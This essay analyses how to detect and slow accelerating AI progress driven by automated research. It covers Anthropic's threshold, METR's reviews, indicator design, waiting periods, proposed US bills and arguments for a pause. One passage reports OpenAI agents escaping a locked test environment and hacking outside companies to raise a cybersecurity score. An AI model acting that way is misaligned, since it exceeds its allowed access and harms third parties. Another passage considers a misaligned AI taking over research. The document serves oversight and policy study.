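- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall capabilities at double the earlier rate. It compares the new rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without such help.
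- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would require 81-fold growth in a year. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

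The condition about causes screens out speed-ups that won't reinforce themselves. In April, Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos were around 2 or higher, so a rule based on slope alone could have triggered a checkpoint. Anthropic credited human research for the speed-up, so the condition about causes would have prevented that. By October, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, so an alarm in April might have been early rather than false.

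Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up progress but something else slows it enough that the overall pace is steady or falling. Anthropic's reason is that the two effects might continue to cancel out. That seems risky. If a chip shortage cut progress from 14 points a year to 7, and AI doubled it back to 14, the curve would stay straight and nobody would have to act. Once the shortage ended, progress could double within months, and an overseer would want to know about AI's contribution before then. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

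### The first test of the threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Among other objections, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

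The next report came out on 14 August. Its public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. Brinsa writes that the company's private estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

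METR was right about the wording. If the old slope is 15 points a year, multiplying it by 1.97 instead of 2 changes the new slope by less than half a point a year, while the slope estimates are uncertain by several points. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but made the result sound clearer than it was.

In its November review, METR judged that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold but posed little catastrophic risk. These judgments are consistent, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low.

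On 2 November, Anthropic amended the documents for its planned share sale to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). METR published its findings on 5 November, and a day later Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

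A day before that declaration, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company expects its research to go. A rule should therefore specify whether it applies to a model or to the company's overall progress.

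Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the declaration. The public learned of it from a document for investors. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next one wasn't due until some time between mid-November and mid-February.

The words "or expect" mattered because METR's slope ratios, which Bot Mutiny lists, ran from 1.1 to 2.9. Under a rule that required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have waited many more months for clearer data. However, a rule based on expectations gives the company a lot of control over when a checkpoint is due. To limit that control, companies could publish numerical forecasts, such as the expected index gain over the next six months, for outsiders to score. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would then have to act sooner.

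A rule could also use the probability that the true slope ratio is above the threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the estimated ratio is 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3, that probability is about 37%. A rule that required a checkpoint at 20% would apply to any estimate above about 1.75, or above about 1.6 if the standard error were 0.5. The company would have a reason to measure progress well, since less precise data would bring the checkpoint forward.

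### How far below the danger level

For a capability trigger, the threshold should be below the danger level by at least the progress that models make before new safeguards are ready. On a straight path,

margin = b × (I + T + R) + J + E

Here b is the slope, I is the longest gap between tests, T is the time a test takes, R is the time needed to prepare safeguards, J allows for a jump and E allows for measurement error. In this example, the overseer tests every three months, each test takes one month and new safeguards take six. J is 6 points, about the size of Mythos's jump, and E is 4 points.

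| Slope | Progress during 10 months | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 11.7 | 21.7 |
| 29 points a year | 24.2 | 34.2 |

In the earlier example, the danger level was 30 points above the best current model. At the old slope, the overseer could wait for another 8 points of progress before holding a checkpoint, but at the new slope the checkpoint is already overdue. The overseer should therefore calculate the margin using the fastest slope that seems plausible over the coming year, because a kink could occur after the threshold is set.

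Anthropic's early policy had a margin of this kind. It required testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and kept a sixfold buffer. If the buffer separated the warning level from the danger level, a model just below the warning level at one test could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next. That would leave a factor of 1.5 before the danger level, which is 38 days of growth at 50-fold a year, or 19 days after a kink that doubled the slope. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large it should be. That is a fair criticism of the sixfold figure, but a company needs a larger margin when it can't calculate a precise one.

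A blowup makes it almost useless to set a checkpoint a fixed number of points below the danger level. If the response takes ten months and the blowup comes at month 24, the checkpoint must come by month 14, when the index has risen by only 6 points. This is true whether the danger level is 20 points above the start or 200, because the curve reaches both at nearly the same time. If each doubling takes at least a month and the danger level is a thousandfold gain, or 50 points, capability reaches it at month 28.5. The checkpoint would then have to come at about 11 points, 39 below the danger level. No overseer would choose a margin that large without evidence of acceleration, so a capability threshold needs a rate trigger alongside it.

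### Several indicators and the cost of false alarms

Combining indicators helps, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose an overseer has four independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year and a 60% chance of detecting a real acceleration in time.

| Checkpoint falls due when | False alarm in a year | Real acceleration detected in time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator gives an alarm | 19% | 97% |
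| At least two do | 1.4% | 82% |
| All four do | Almost never | 13% |

Requiring two alarms is a good compromise. The indicators won't be independent, especially if several come from the same benchmarks. A better set might include the slope of an index, the share of research that AI leads, a careful measure of labour uplift and the generation time. The share of code that AI writes was once useful but can't rise much further. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems.

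False alarms delay useful products and take safety staff away from other work. After several of them, people may also start to ignore the alarm. Anthropic's policy describes a more serious problem: if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An AI company has an obvious interest in that argument, but it is still a good reason not to let one noisy signal stop a single company for long. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that applies to every leading developer.

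How sensitive the alarm should be depends on what action it triggers. If missing a real acceleration would be 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of a real one passes 5%. If it would be only three times as harmful, the probability should be above 25%. One weak signal could therefore justify extra tests or an outside review, while restrictions on development should require stronger evidence.

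Anthropic has used staged responses before. In 2024 it replaced its threshold for AI that can copy itself and operate independently with a checkpoint. Reaching it led to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not automatically trigger stricter protections. The current policy suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might also make sense for automated research. After what happened in August, adding them seems well justified.

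### What outsiders need to see

Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks have come from the AI companies themselves. Even an outside evaluation can depend on the company's data. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR signed off on the final text.

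Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a model above the research-automation threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In August it concluded that its models hadn't, so the policy didn't require a review of that conclusion, though METR did one anyway. The November declaration may not have changed this, since the requirement applies to individual models and Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold. Outside review should start when a model nears the threshold, because a second opinion is most useful then.

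Ord proposes making the leading companies report their generation times, which would give outsiders a signal that doesn't depend on benchmarks. For each generation, a company could report when the previous model became available to most researchers, when its successor did, and when it expects the next one. METR has already used such internal dates at Anthropic. Ord wants separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, because one loop can shorten while the other stays the same.

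A jump would usually leave generation times unchanged. A kink might shorten them once or not at all, but a blowup would require them to keep shrinking. If generations take 12, 6 and 3 months and keep halving, the blowup would come at month 24. A rule that required a checkpoint whenever the next generation was planned to take less than four months would trigger one at month 18. A rule that required a checkpoint whenever the next generation was planned to take less than two thirds as long as the last would trigger one at month 12, but an ordinary change of schedule could also trigger it.

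Companies could also manipulate the figures, for example by calling a minor update a new generation, or by updating a model continuously so that no generation has a clear end. A steady generation time also doesn't prove that progress is steady, since each generation could bring a larger gain than the last. Companies should therefore also report the index gain for each generation, and let an outside evaluator check both figures against training records. It would also make sense to require a checkpoint whenever the planned generation time is shorter than the time needed to test a model and prepare safeguards. Otherwise the next model could be in use before the overseer had finished with the last one.

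## How long a checkpoint should hold progress back

A checkpoint is useful only if it holds development back long enough for people to run safety tests on the new model, find and fix the causes of any failures, and give people outside the company time to prepare.

Testing is often the shortest of these tasks. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

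If a test takes one month and new safeguards take six, as in the earlier example, a 75-day wait covers the test and a quarter of the work on safeguards. The test may also get slower. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) predicts that waits will lengthen as models improve, because short tests are less likely to reveal problems with swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. An overseer should therefore treat any fixed wait as a minimum and keep the model on hold until it has also passed its tests.

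### What each shape requires

After a jump, one long review may be enough. If a model scores 5.8 points above a trend of 14 points a year, as Mythos did on Anthropic's index, stopping all progress for five months returns the curve to that trend. The overseer can then return to the old schedule.

After a kink, the schedule of checks has to change permanently. If the slope rises from 14 to 29 points a year, an overseer who wants to check every 7 points must do so about every three months instead of every six. More frequent checks don't slow progress unless development stops for them. To bring the average back to 14 points a year, each check would have to pause development for about three months, so development would be paused about half the time.

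In a blowup, progress eventually becomes too fast for any response of fixed length. On the earlier curve that blows up at month 24, a seven-month response that starts at month 18 is ready a month too late. Starting earlier helps with one danger level, but there is less time to prepare for the next, so the overseer has to slow progress.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability gains must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included a "speed limit". A company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

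The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies have long used models for smaller jobs, such as writing code to filter data, so Amodei wanted a rule that didn't ban all use of AI in AI research.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research to improve later ones. Amodei said this wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

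A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. By Ord's theorem, this rules out a blowup in the mathematical sense, as long as no gain can feed back into research until its waiting period ends.

But the wait doesn't limit the size of each gain. Suppose a company can build the next model almost instantly once a wait ends, and successive models gain 5, 10 and 20 points. After three 75-day waits, or 225 days, the total gain is 35 points, compared with 8.6 points at a steady 14 points a year. If the gains keep doubling, the total reaches 155 points after five waits, or 375 days. Ord's paper came out before Amodei's proposal, so this is a deduction from the theorem, not Ord's own finding.

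In practice, research continues during the wait, with people and older models doing the work. Ord gives an equation that fits this situation better:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

A fixed delay T makes the speed of progress depend on capability a time T earlier. This rules out a blowup but still allows super-exponential growth. For example, if the speed is f(A) = A² per year, where A is capability and starts at 1, the curve blows up after one year without a delay. With a delay of 73 days, capability is only about 3 after one year. It reaches about 150 after two years and passes 1,000 within another three months. On this curve, the delay gives the overseer more than an extra year before explosive growth but does not prevent it.

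### Limiting the gain too

A holding period must therefore be paired with a limit on the gain per generation. The table shows the largest average gain that would keep progress at or below a chosen slope if each new model arrives as soon as the previous holding period ends.

| Waiting period | Generations a year | Limit for 14 points a year | Limit for 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
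| 60 days | 6.1 | 2.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 75 days | 4.9 | 2.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 6.9 points | 14.3 points |

A company can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so a strict limit might force it to discard a finished model. The overseer could instead make the wait depend on the gain:

wait = gain ÷ permitted slope

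At a permitted slope of 14 points a year, a 5-point gain requires a wait of 4.3 months, a 10-point gain 8.6 months, and a 20-point gain 17 months. The same 35 points now take two and a half years instead of 225 days. A blowup becomes a straight line on the index, although time horizons still grow exponentially.

Measurement error is a problem for this rule. If scores are typically off by 2 points, a model that really gained 3 points might appear to have gained 1 or 5, which would make its wait one month or more than four. An overseer could reduce the problem by using a single ceiling that rises steadily from a fixed date, so that errors don't accumulate from one model to the next. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look weaker on the index, so an outside evaluator would need to run some of the tests.

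Limits on inputs avoid some of these difficulties because computers are easier to count than capabilities are to measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 262. But the model rules out a blowup driven by software alone, which is the case where a limit on compute would be least reliable.

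*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the compute a company uses for research and development, a progressive tax below that cap, and a separate cap on single training runs. An overseer could adjust the caps and the tax as evidence comes in, which helps when nobody can yet tell a kink from a blowup.

### How much time the waits would buy

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to a superhuman AI researcher and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

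| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because they use the same model. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions. They rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

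The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait. At 29 points a year, a 75-day wait leaves them with a model 6 points behind the newest one, and a 14-day wait leaves them about 1 point behind. A wait also doesn't slow the people and computers that contribute to progress, which may be why the AI Futures Project's model gives shorter delays than the A² curve.

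As Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would delay progress by only about four months. A linear extrapolation from their two results suggests that a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, so the agency's power to lengthen the wait matters more than the wait's initial length.

Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic may lose a lot of business, but Lifland's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The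 extra safety staff may therefore be worth more than the delay.

### Ways around the wait

Some improvements don't need a new model. Ord's list of feedback loops includes AI that fine-tunes its own weights or changes the software around it. A company could keep improving an approved model this way while waiting for its successor. It could also reduce the computing power the model needs and so run more copies of it as researchers on the same computers, although no copy would score higher on a capability index. A rule would have to cover the whole system, including its software, and track the total amount of AI labour.

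The word "significantly" leaves another gap. If only gains of 3 points or more count, a company could release ten models that each gain 2.5 points over the one before and never have to wait. annawang's version closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the second model in the series would be 5 points ahead and would have to wait.

Companies can also use a model before it finishes training. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout a training run, and a late copy may be almost as capable as the final model. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, staff could already have used such a copy for weeks. annawang would require the company to send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact copy, and then wait before using that copy for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise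 to 90. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to stop one that is already causing harm.

This rule is stricter than Amodei's, which bars only research on capabilities. A ban on nearly all internal use is easier to check, because nobody has to decide whether work is "aimed at" making models more capable. Amodei's rule has the advantage of letting a company use its best model for safety research first, which could help a lot if AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. The two rules could be combined, with a short ban on all use except testing, then a period when the company may use the model only for safety research.

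Neither rule stops training. annawang decided against a pause because it would encourage developers to save fewer copies for testing, and because improvements in algorithms would pile up during it, creating a backlog called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if progress can largely catch up with its old path and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it. An overseer can reduce the risk of a burst by lifting restrictions gradually.

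Rivals who don't wait are a harder problem. In 75 days, a rival moving at 29 points a year advances 6 points. The company that waits also makes some progress, so it gives up less ground than that, but it could still lose its lead. Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone waited. Binding rules change those incentives, but an American law might not bind developers in other countries.

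### Proposals in Washington

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), more than 1,200 people urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary. They weren't asking for an immediate pause.

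OpenAI backed the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down. The case for preparing early is strong, because companies and governments would struggle to agree on how to slow development in the middle of a blowup. The signatories did not specify what should trigger a slowdown or how strong it should be.

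The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that its commitments are voluntary. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In early December, the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors don't slow progress by themselves, but a waiting period would need people like them to check that companies observe it.

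*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress on 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
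| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Regulators could limit growth in capabilities or inputs |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act is the best suited to a feedback loop. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and regulators could require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of research. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research. Under the MONITOR Act, approval at release could come too late if a company had already used the model to build its successor.

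The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not take effect until June 2028. At 29 points a year, models would gain more than 40 points over those 18 months. The government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but during that period it would have hardly any way to slow progress without stopping it.

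### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies are seeking rules that suit them and burden their competitors. It has some force, because a company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

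But the details of the plan weaken the charge. The waiting period applies to frontier models, so it would delay companies like Anthropic most. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for the opposite. The wording of a law could still favour the leader. A rule that delayed any model much better than its own company's last one would hold back followers even while they were catching up, whereas a rule that delayed only models beyond the existing frontier would mostly hold back the leader.

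Competition with other countries is a more serious objection. A slower United States could lose its lead to China, and Amodei himself writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". As Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei answers that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including bills on chip exports. This answer works for a delay of a few months but not for one longer than the lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage over developers abroad.

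Delay also harms people who need new treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But his waiting period would still let people use a new model in medicine, and would delay only later models, by a few months on Lifland's figures. A general pause would delay all of these benefits for as long as it lasted.

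### The case for a full pause

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group starts from its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system reliably share human aims. If a misaligned one took over AI research, it would shape all the models after it. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

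Lifland argues that safety research needs many more years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown of that length requires an international agreement. Pausing now would allow time to negotiate one and would show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, Lifland thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

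Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also calls the 14-day commitment far too weak. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude lead to the dangerous stage, so six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. In an earlier post, he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

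Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states would continue, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also argues against a complete pause, because nobody can time it precisely. A pause that starts too early uses up time before safety researchers have the most relevant systems to study, and it prevents everyone from learning when the critical period will be.

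The timing argument is stronger if the current acceleration is a kink that will fade, and weaker if a superhuman AI researcher really is a year away, since a pause in December 2026 could then hardly be too early. Whether a pause is feasible also depends on how China would respond, which nobody can know without negotiating.

The two sides disagree most about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a lot, while Lifland thinks in terms of many years, and neither has a reliable way to measure the work that remains. But a government that wanted to keep both options open could start with a waiting period, which would require auditors with records of every frontier model and of how companies use them. Enforcing a pause would require the same auditors and records.
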